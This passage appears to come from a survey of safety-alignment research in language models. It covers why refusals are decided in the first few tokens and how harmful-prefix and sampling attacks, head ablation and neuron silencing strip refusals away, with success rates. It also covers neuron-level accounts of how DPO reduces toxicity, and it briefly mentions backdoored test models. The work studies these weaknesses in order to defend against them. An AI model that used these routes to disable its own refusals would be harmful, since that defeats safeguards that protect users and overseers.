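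Qi and colleagues suggest why training would mainly change the first words. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples that people wrote, and people don't naturally write half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. RLHF has the sampling problem described in the previous section. Once the policy reliably opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

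### Harm as a running forecast

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this intuition into a proof. It starts from a harm score between 0 and 1 for every complete response. After the first *t* tokens, let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the average harm score over all the ways in which the model might finish:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t\big]$$

This is a running forecast. Before the model writes anything, *h*<sub>0</sub> is the average harm for the prompt, and after the last token the forecast equals the actual score. Such a forecast is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next token is the same as its value now. (If we could predict that the forecast was about to rise, it should already have risen.)

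Let Δ<sub>*t*</sub> be the change in the forecast when token *t* appears. Young defines the harm information at position *t* as the average squared change, *I<sub>t</sub>* = E[Δ<sub>*t*</sub>²]. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Harm}) = \sum_t I_t$$

Harm information therefore measures how much of the uncertainty about the outcome disappears at each token.

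The next step is to find what training does at each position. A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives the gradient of expected harm as the average of the harm score times ∇log *P*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the model's probability for the response. Since log *P*(*y*) is a sum over tokens and the harm score is *h*<sub>0</sub> plus a sum of changes, multiplying them pairs every change in the forecast with every token. Nearly all the pairs average out to zero. A change that came before a given token is already fixed when the model draws that token, and the token's ∇log *P* has an average of zero. A change that comes afterwards has an average of zero whichever token the model draws. Only the pairs at the same position survive:

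$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A position contributes to the gradient only if the token chosen there changes the forecast. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of tokens that determines the harm score. Beyond this horizon, the forecast no longer changes, so every covariance is zero and training to reduce expected harm has no direct effect. If the horizon is gradual, the size of the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of *I<sub>t</sub>*.

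### A two-token example

In a simple example with a two-token response, the first token refuses with probability 0.6 and complies with probability 0.4, and the response is harmful if and only if the first token complies. The predicted probability of harm starts at 0.4 and moves to 0 or 1 once the first token is chosen. The variance of the outcome is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the first token accounts for all of it.

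Now suppose that the second token reverses a compliant start half the time. Average harm drops to 0.2. The first token moves the forecast to either 0 or 0.5, so position one contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.06 to the variance. The second token matters only after a compliant start, where it moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0 or 1, so position two contributes 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.10. The total is 0.16, the variance of an outcome with probability 0.2.

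The gradients are also easy to calculate if each choice has its own adjustable log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The table includes a third case, in which training has already reduced compliant starts to 1% but has not changed how often the model reverses them.

| Case | Harm information, position 1 | Harm information, position 2 | Gradient, position 1 | Gradient, position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% compliant starts, never reversed | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
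| 40% compliant starts, half reversed | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1% compliant starts, half reversed | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

In the second row, position two has more harm information than position one but a smaller gradient. This is possible because harm information limits only how large the gradient can be. The third row illustrates the point about RLHF above. The gradient at position two has shrunk to a fortieth of its earlier size because the model so rarely produces a compliant start. If something does produce one, the response still becomes harmful half the time.

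### Predictable tokens teach little

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains the same pattern by how predictable text becomes, without any forecast of harm. After a few words of a refusal, even a base model can guess much of what follows. When fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a recorded token, the gradient with respect to that token's raw score (its score before conversion to a probability) is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives the token. A token with a probability of 0.1 therefore produces a gradient of 0.9, while one with a probability of 0.99 produces a gradient of only 0.01.

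If the base model is nearly certain of every token after some position, then a limited number of small steps of supervised fine-tuning or DPO will provably leave its later predictions almost unchanged. Real models are not that certain. Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response. The average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They note that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well. But an average probability of 0.5 still leaves a gradient with an average magnitude of 0.5 on that token's raw score (its logit). The mechanism can therefore account for a weaker signal at later positions, but the near-zero signal in the theorem is an idealisation.

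Both explanations imply that most of the learning happens where a response commits to refusing or complying, and that more of the same training would do little for later positions. They rest on different assumptions. Young averages over the model's own responses, as RLHF does, and assumes that the early tokens determine how harmful the response is. Lyu and colleagues average over recorded responses, as supervised fine-tuning and DPO do, and assume that the later tokens are predictable. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, the exact wording of an apology may be hard to predict but make no difference to harm, in which case fine-tuning would change late tokens that a harm penalty would leave alone. In a model trained both ways, the change could be concentrated in the early tokens for both reasons.

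The predictability account also implies that a response can open safely and still become harmful. Lyu and colleagues confirmed that harmful text in the middle of a refusal can make the rest of the response harmful.

### Is shallow alignment unavoidable?

Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation, seems too strong. A sharp horizon after a few tokens would mean that nothing later affects the harm score, so a response that began to comply but broke off after one sentence would count as just as harmful as one that gave the full instructions. A sensible reward model would score them differently.

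The formula for the exact optimum in the previous section reweights every complete response by its reward, including responses that share a compliant opening. Suppose the reference model switches to a refusal after such an opening 1% of the time, and switching has the same scaled reward advantage of 8 that the refusal had in the earlier example. The optimal policy would then switch 97% of the time. So the ordinary RLHF objective does favour refusing even after a compliant opening, provided that the reward model rewards the switch. But training rarely samples those openings, and it stops long before the optimum.

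Young also proves that, for a small harm penalty, the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to its harm information. The proof assumes that each position has its own parameters, but a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training that changes the prediction of the first token also changes later predictions. In an appendix, Young drops this assumption and finds that late predictions can change, but that the changes past the harm horizon are uncorrelated with harm. If this is right, an aligned model should differ from its base model late in a harmful response but be no more likely to abandon it, which can be tested.

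The available measurements fit the first half of that prediction. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. The paper attributes the decline to the fact that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradients from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only its own term. But that applies to any training on text, so it does not explain why refusal in particular should be shallow.

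Their other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the late changes are irrelevant to safety. They looked at which tokens the base model gave a higher probability than the aligned model did, and most were punctuation, formatting and common words. When they penalised those tokens during generation, which exaggerates the difference between the two models, the rate of harmful continuations after a four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Exaggerating a difference that had nothing to do with harm should not have had this effect. Four tokens is still early, though, so changes further into the response might still be irrelevant to safety.

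### Training that reaches deeper

The most direct remedy is to train the model to refuse even after its response has begun harmfully. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's chat version on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a response that switched abruptly from a harmful answer to a refusal. The harmful part was empty in half of the examples and up to 100 tokens long in the rest. To keep the model useful, they also included ordinary instructions with the model's original answers. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 4.5% of cases, down from 57%. Its win rate against a standard comparison model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

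The gains against other attacks varied. For attacks that change how tokens are sampled, the success rate fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on one set of requests and from 54.9% to 11.3% on the 330 instructions. For prompts with adversarially optimised text attached, it fell only from 36.5% to 18.4% on those instructions. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the training. The training also gave only partial protection deep into a response. Zhang and colleagues found that, after 500 tokens of harmful text, a version of Gemma-2-9B with this type of training refused in 47% to 61% of cases across four sets of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

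Young derives how strong such training has to be. The proposed objective adds a penalty at every position in a harmful text, which is larger when the model gives a low probability to "recovery" tokens such as "Sorry". Past the harm horizon, the best achievable probability of a recovery token is

$$P^*(\text{recover}) = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(p_0) + b\big)$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the base model's probability of such a token, logit(*p*<sub>0</sub>) is its log-odds, σ converts log-odds back to a probability, and *b* is the strength of the penalty at that position. A probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.6. A shift of 4 brings this to −0.6, which is a probability of about 36%. If the base model's probability were one in ten thousand, the same shift would give only about 0.5%. Recovery is therefore expensive to teach in places where the base model would hardly ever turn back, which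 probably includes the later parts of a long harmful answer. The formula also counts tokens, and a word like "I" can appear in a harmful answer as easily as in a refusal.

DPO can also suppress later tokens, because it trains on recorded harmful responses and lowers the probability of all their tokens, including those that follow a harmful opening. The theorem about expected harm does not describe this directly. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured the effect on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5). They started from versions with the safety training removed and trained small add-on weight matrices instead of the full networks. They measured suppression as the drop in the log-probability of each token in a harmful response. On this measure, even standard DPO was not especially shallow. The drop averaged 3.3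 over positions 20 to 100, so a typical token there had become about 27 times less likely.

Kumar and colleagues then sorted the preference pairs from easy to hard and trained on them in three stages, using the model from each stage as the reference model for the next. Suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose 2.7-fold to 9.0, and total suppression rose about threefold. The staged method thus seems to have strengthened the effect throughout the response, and it did not shift the effect towards later tokens. This is roughly as expected, since each new reference model lets the policy move further from where it started.

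A model can also become much less likely to produce a particular recorded harmful text and still produce another with the same content. When given a harmful opening, the models still gave harmful responses in 34% to 60% of cases after standard DPO and 15% to 29% after the staged version. The claim that shallowness is unavoidable is too general, but none of these methods has made a model reliably safe at every depth.

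### Refusal that depends on where a turn begins

Zhang and colleagues found evidence that a model can still represent text as harmful while continuing a harmful answer. In a chat model's input, a fixed marker shows where the assistant's turn starts, and safety training repeatedly pairs this marker with refusals. When the researchers inserted the marker again in the middle of a harmful response, without changing any weights, well-aligned models often broke off and refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

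Linear probes can also tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. Probes that read the activations at the reinserted marker reached more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out conversations in many families of open models. Probes that read the most recent token of the response did consistently worse. The information needed to recognise the harm was present deep into the response and was easiest to read at the marker.

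The return of refusals shows that the network can also use this information. But in a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, reinserting the marker restored fewer refusals, although the probe still detected nearly all the harmful text. These results suggest that the link between recognising harm and refusing is shallow in many chat models, because training has tied it closely to the start of a turn.

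### Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying with its first word. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so whether it refuses could be determined before the reasoning, during it, or at the switch to the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open models. They sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers for each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same chain of thought. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

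To find where in a reasoning chain the outcome was settled, the researchers took 32 prompts per model on which different chains led to different outcomes. They cut each chain off after every sentence and had the model continue from each cut ten times. The shrinking spread of outcomes gives a nearly direct, sentence-by-sentence measurement of harm information. In a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning from its larger R1 model, most of the spread disappeared within the first few sentences, and often after the first. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the spread shrank gradually over the whole chain.

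Evidence from the models' internals is less consistent. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer and applied it along the chain of thought. In several models that often complied with harmful requests, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. This drop, which they call the refusal cliff, was small or absent in better-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking.

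To look for a cause, Yin and colleagues measured how much each attention head raised or lowered the score at the cliff. A few heads lowered it strongly. Ablating 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%, from around 30% on one standard set of requests. Fine-tuning on only 700 examples, chosen for their steepest drops, reduced the rate on that set to between 3% and 5%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an ablated head may serve other purposes, that the rest of the network may compensate for its loss, and that ablating too many heads makes the output collapse.

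The probe could also have learned to detect harmful subject matter instead of refusal, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations. A high score in the middle of the reasoning would then mean that the model represents the request as harmful, not that it is on course to refuse.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied some of the same DeepSeek models and found the drop at the opposite end. They took internal directions associated with refusal from ordinary chat versions of the same model families and tracked their strength in the reasoning models. The directions were about as strong as in the chat versions while the reasoning models read the request, but weakened sharply at the first token of reasoning. Making the reasoning begin with a single safety-related word reduced harmful answers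 from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

The two findings may be compatible, because they come from measuring different things. If the probe responds mainly to harmful content, its score could stay high throughout the reasoning even though the refusal signal had already disappeared at the first token. The sampling results suggest that these models settle the outcome early, at least on prompts where they might either refuse or comply. But interventions at the start and at the end of the reasoning both reduced harmful answers, so neither stage can be the whole explanation.

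These DeepSeek models are a poor guide to how RLHF affects reasoning, because they learned by imitating a larger model's output and, according to Yamaguchi and colleagues, their developers document no safety training for them. GPT-OSS-20B had safety training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning about safety policies, and it showed the gradual pattern, though a single model is weak evidence. Gradual reasoning also doesn't seem to protect the answer that follows it, since gpt-oss's refusals fell sharply once a harmful answer was under way.

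Reinforcement learning can also concentrate the change at a chosen point in the response. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, then a reply. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the decision was right for the conversation and whether a reply followed. The KL divergence from the same model before this training, given the same instructions, was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply. For Llama, the share of safe replies in conversations that built up to a harmful request over several turns rose from 60% to 90%. It also wrongly refused more harmless requests on one test, 20.4% compared with 10.0%. The change was still concentrated in a short stretch of text, and overwriting the decision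 could make the reply safer or less safe.

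## How training reduces toxic text at the level of single neurons

Researchers have traced, at the level of individual neurons, how DPO, a preference-training method, makes a base model swear and insult less. A 2024 study of GPT2-medium proposed that DPO trains the model to bypass a few neurons that promote toxic words. A later study tested this explanation on four models and found that it accounts for only a small part of the reduction in toxicity.

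### Neurons that promote toxic words

Each MLP neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. If we ignore the layers between the neuron and the output, neuron *i* changes the raw score of token *w* by

$$m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, $v_i$ its output vector and $e_w$ the token's vector. Only the activation depends on the text. The other factor comes straight from the weights, so researchers can list the words a neuron promotes without running the model. A negative activation reverses the effect and makes those words less likely.

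To look for toxic neurons in GPT2-medium, Lee and colleagues ranked the model's 98,304 neurons by how closely their output vectors matched the probe's toxicity direction and kept the top 128. Many of the closest matches promote recognisable groups of related words. One neuron in layer 19 promotes several swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", while one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Lee and colleagues subtracted the layer-19 neuron's output vector in the ablation experiment described earlier.

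They also took 295 prompts that GPT2-medium continued with a particular swear word and tracked that word's probability through the network. The largest increases all came from MLP layers, which supports studying neurons rather than attention heads for this kind of text.

### The proposed bypass

Lee and colleagues then trained GPT2-medium with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was the model's normal output. To produce the rejected one, they used their probe to push the model's activations towards toxicity during generation. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

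The toxic neurons were still there afterwards. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart before training, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. However, the toxic neurons fired less on the same prompts. DPO had shifted the residual stream *x* by a fairly consistent amount δ, which lowered its match with each toxic neuron's input vector *k*:

$$k\cdot x_{\text{after}} = k\cdot x_{\text{before}} + k\cdot\delta$$

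If *k* · *x* was 2 before training and *k* · δ is −2.5, the match drops to −0.5. GPT2-medium's activation function (GELU) turns 2 into an activation of about 1.95 and −0.5 into about −0.15, so a neuron that had strongly promoted a swear word now slightly discourages it. Neither *k* nor the neuron's output vector has to change.

The shift came from tiny contributions by thousands of neurons in earlier layers, whose output vectors changed slightly during training. Most of those vectors moved in the opposite direction to δ, yet their contributions point along δ. Lee and colleagues explain this by the activation function, which gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. Most neurons are inactive on any given text, so the model multiplies the change in their output vectors by a small negative number, which reverses its direction.

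To check this account, the researchers made seven of the most toxic neurons in the trained model easier to activate, without retraining it. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. DPO had therefore not erased GPT2-medium's ability to produce toxic text.

The experiment shows that these neurons can still produce toxic text, but it is less clear that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by bypassing them. Greatly amplifying a neuron that promotes swear words might make a model swear no matter how DPO had reduced its swearing.

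The tiny weight changes are also weak evidence about safety training specifically. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL term keeps each weight near its starting value and so spreads small changes across many weights. They contrast this with an earlier study that fine-tuned on synthetic tasks without a KL term and found changes concentrated in late layers. But a short fine-tuning run will leave most weights nearly unchanged under many objectives, and nobody in this line of work has compared DPO runs that differ only in the strength of the KL term.

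### Testing the bypass in four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025). They applied DPO to four base models: GPT2-medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same 1,199 prompts as the first study but scored the outputs with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, instead of Perspective API, so the scores for GPT2-medium differ between the two studies. Andrew Lee, who led the first study, is also an author of the second.

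If DPO reduces toxic text by lowering the activation of toxic neurons, lowering it directly in the base model should produce most of the same reduction. To test this, the researchers picked the 256 neurons in each model whose output vectors best matched a toxicity probe. They measured each neuron's average activation after DPO, over all the prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt, and fixed the neuron at that value in the base model. They did not fix the activations of any other neurons.

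| Toxicity score | GPT2-medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Base model, 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Share of DPO's effect explained by the 256 | 24% | 2.5% | 16.5% | 3.1% |
| Base model, all four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.278 |

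In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.255, while the patch lowered it by 0.008. Using a stricter definition of a toxic neuron did not explain more of DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues kept only neurons with a recognisably toxic word among the ten words each neuron promoted most, which left 59 neurons in GPT2-medium but only 3 to 14 in each of the larger models. Patching these neurons explained about 20% of the effect in GPT2-medium and less than 2% in the others.

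The toxic neurons matter out of proportion to their number. The 256 in Llama-3.1-8B are about 0.06% of its MLP neurons and explain 3% of the effect. But the bypass explanation works best in the one model for which Lee and colleagues proposed it, which is also by far the smallest and oldest of the four. This is a reason to be cautious about any mechanism based on evidence from a single small network.

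### Small shifts across every neuron

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron writes along the toxicity direction $\hat{w}$ before and after DPO:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{before}}\,v_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}}\,v_i^{\text{after}}\right)\cdot\hat{w}$$

A positive Δ means that the neuron pushes less towards toxicity, or more against it, after training. The output vectors hardly change, so Δ is close to the fall in activation multiplied by $v_i\cdot\hat{w}$, the neuron's alignment with toxicity. Neurons with a positive Δ form four groups, depending on whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation starts out positive or negative. The table gives an invented example for each group, with an alignment of 0.5 or −0.5, and the group's actual share of the neurons with a positive Δ.

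| Output vector | Activation before and after | Toxicity written before and after | Share in GPT2-medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | 0.80 → 1.00 | −0.40 → −0.50 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The last row covers anti-toxic neurons with negative activations. These neurons write towards toxicity because the two minus signs cancel, and DPO reduces this effect by moving their activations closer to zero. They are common in GPT2-medium, where 87% of all neurons have negative activations on average, compared with about half in the three larger models.

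Patching all four groups together reproduced most of DPO's effect in every model and exceeded it in GPT2-medium and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching every toxic neuron with a positive activation, a far larger set than the top 256, lowered the score only to 0.488. Adding the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations lowered it to 0.465, and adding the toxic neurons with negative activations lowered it to 0.391. Adding the anti-toxic neurons with positive activations lowered it to 0.278, bringing the total reduction to about 85% of DPO's.

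The four groups are better understood as a way to sort neurons than as four separate mechanisms. They cover every combination of signs, so together they contain every neuron with a positive Δ, which is more than half the network. The definition also determines the direction in which each group's activations move. If a toxic neuron contributes less toxicity while its output vector is unchanged, its activation must have fallen. The experiment shows, as the projections alone could not, that these shifts can lower the toxicity of the text the model writes, even though most of them are very small and occur in neurons with no obvious link to toxic words.

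Damage from fixing half of a network's neurons at constant values is unlikely to explain the drop in toxicity alone. When Yang and colleagues instead patched the neurons that DPO had moved towards toxicity, the toxicity score rose in all four models, from 0.496 to 0.536 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT2-medium. Patching the four groups did harm the models slightly, since their continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped a little less with the real text.

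DPO moves nearly as many neurons towards toxicity as away from it. In Llama-3.1-8B, 53% of neurons wrote less toxicity after DPO and 47% wrote more. The widest split was 58% to 42%, in GPT2-medium. The size of a neuron's shift was almost uncorrelated with the toxicity of its output vector. DPO therefore doesn't seem to single out toxic neurons, and the overall reduction is what remains after large opposing changes mostly cancel. A slim majority can still be enough in a network this large. If every shift in Llama-3.1-8B had the same effect, a 53–47 split among its 458,752 neurons would leave a surplus of about 28,000 reducing toxicity.

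Sorting neurons by their effect on toxicity depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT2-medium, corresponding roughly to curse words, milder insults and sexual terms, about three quarters of the neurons were toxic along at least one direction and anti-toxic along another. During DPO, about the same proportion moved towards one kind of toxicity and away from another. The researchers could no longer sort the neurons into coherent groups and went back to the single probe. Whether a neuron counts as anti-toxic may therefore depend on the kind of toxicity being measured.

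In both studies, DPO's changes are small and widely distributed, but the researchers disagree about how those changes reduce toxicity. Lee and colleagues argue that they shift the residual stream so that a few toxic neurons downstream stay inactive. Yang and colleagues argue that the small shifts mostly reduce toxicity directly, by changing what every layer adds to the residual stream.

### Reproducing the effect without training

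If many small shifts are sufficient, the same result should be possible without DPO. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of a base model's neurons by 1% each, lowering them where the neuron's output vector pointed towards toxicity and raising them where it pointed away. The method requires a toxicity direction but no preference pairs, weight changes or knowledge of what DPO does to the model.

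The edited models were no more toxic than the ones trained with DPO. Llama-3.1-8B had a toxicity score of 0.241 with either method, while Mistral-7B scored 0.125 after editing and 0.191 after DPO. Editing 80% of the neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 0.045. The researchers also tried replacing the probe with the average difference between the token vectors of five swear words and five friendly words such as "thanks" and "peace". With 60% of neurons edited, this did slightly better than DPO in two models and slightly worse in the other two.

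Editing is reported to outperform DPO, but it may do so partly by making ordinary writing worse. Llama-3.1-8B's overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.221 after DPO, but to 0.196 after the 55% edit. The edit's shifts all push the same way, unlike DPO's. The edit shows that thousands of tiny coordinated changes are enough to suppress toxic words, but it doesn't explain why DPO's changes are much less orderly.

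Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities, which fits their results and those of Lee and colleagues. They also conclude that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring these capabilities back, but this does not obviously follow. If the protection consists of hundreds of thousands of small shifts, disturbing a few neurons at random should remove very little of it, and undoing the rest would take either a targeted change or a broad one. Yang and colleagues did not test random disturbances.

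### How far the toxicity result extends

This kind of toxicity is unusually easy to study in single neurons because a swear word is only one or two tokens. One neuron's output vector can promote a swear word directly, but no single vector could promote a working plan for fraud. Such a plan may also contain no offensive words, and classifiers such as Detoxify and Perspective API would probably score a politely worded one as harmless. The scores in these studies therefore measure how offensive the text sounds, and we can't assume that a model suppresses dangerous instructions in the same way.

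All four models were base models, which continue a given text, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. None had been trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests, so these experiments cannot show how a chat model refuses.

The training also used DPO instead of RLHF with a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues expect similar neuron groups after supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, because those methods also keep the model close to where it started, but they leave this to future work. The toxic text in each training pair came from pushing GPT2-medium's activations along a toxicity probe. Training a model to avoid such text could exaggerate how closely the change lines up with such a probe, so training on ordinary human comparisons would be a cleaner test.

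### New functions or old ones

In both studies, DPO used neurons that already made certain words more or less likely. More recently, researchers have studied whether fine-tuning generally builds new functions or adjusts ones that pretraining has already produced.

Explaining the reduction in toxic text neuron by neuron makes sense only if individual neurons have functions that we can describe. Yang and colleagues doubted that they do, because many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and counted this against the original explanation. For several years, interpretability researchers mostly preferred sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Opinion has moved back towards neurons in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons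 are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the model's activations as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John".

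Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, similarly concluded that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one dominant function. They also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. This appears to conflict with the toxicity results, where weak activations seem to account for much of the reduction. Both findings could be right, because a change that barely affects prediction in general may still affect a narrow behaviour such as swearing. A fairly direct test would be to remove the weak activations from a model trained with DPO and measure its toxicity.

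*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions and concludes that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, a result that may also help auditors find hidden behaviours. But these models had been deliberately trained to have unwanted behaviours. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger, and others had picked up broad misbehaviour from narrow training or a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour may change it quite differently from the long and varied training behind a chat assistant.

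Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, studied refusal rather than toxicity. They compared eight Llama and Qwen chat models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, with the corresponding base models. The chat models had been through their developers' full post-training, so the results do not isolate the effect of DPO or RLHF. The method, contrastive neuron attribution, compares how strongly each neuron fires on harmful and harmless prompts and selects the 0.1% of neurons with the largest average difference.

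Silencing the selected neurons in the chat models reduced refusals on a standard set of 100 harmful requests from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 86% to 18% in Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by at most one percentage point. The same procedure also found neurons in the base models that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. In the two model families examined layer by layer, these neurons were in the last tenth of the network in both the base and chat versions. Silencing or amplifying them in a base model changed the content of its text but did not make it start refusing. Herring and colleagues infer that the neurons that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones form during pretraining, and that fine-tuning gives them control over refusal.

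This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the neurons matter in chat models. Finding similar neurons in the same layers doesn't show that they are the same neurons. Selecting neurons by the raw difference in activation may also favour late layers, because activations there tend to be larger. And since a base model seldom refuses, there is little refusal to remove, so the comparison rests mostly on the finding that amplifying the neurons didn't create any. Putting the base model's weights for these neurons back into the chat model would be a stronger test of what fine-tuning changed.

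The refusal rates were measured by counting keywords. When another AI model scored how far the responses complied, the scores rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models. In many cases, the Llama models may have dropped only the wording of a refusal, without giving a useful harmful answer.

Other studies have identified different neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identifies about 5% of neurons as responsible for safe behaviour, fifty times the share that Herring and colleagues silenced. These overlap heavily with the neurons responsible for helpfulness, but the two behaviours need different patterns of activation, and pushing the shared neurons towards the helpful pattern made the models less safe. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two ways of scoring each neuron's contribution to an output. The two methods shared few top-ranked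 neurons, yet a single edit based on either one made a model refuse requests involving hate or crime. Editing randomly chosen neurons in the same layers did not work, so the choice of neurons matters, but evidently more than one choice works. One method worked better for Llama and the other for Qwen. A list of "refusal neurons" is therefore probably one of several sets that can control the behaviour in that model, and finding one does not show that training relied on it.

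## How the model goes from recognising harm to refusing

A refusal involves at least three steps. The model has to represent the request as harmful (detection), turn that representation into a decision not to help (routing), and open its response with words such as "I cannot". The last step is the best understood, because even a base model will usually continue a refusal once given the first few words. Detection and routing happen earlier, in the residual stream, while the model is reading the prompt. Nearly all the evidence about these two steps comes from open chat models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters, trained for safety with supervised fine-tuning, preference methods or both.

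### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, which are the last tokens the model reads before it answers. For each layer *l* and token position *i*, they averaged the activations *h* over each set of prompts and subtracted one average from the other:

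$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} h_i^{(l)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

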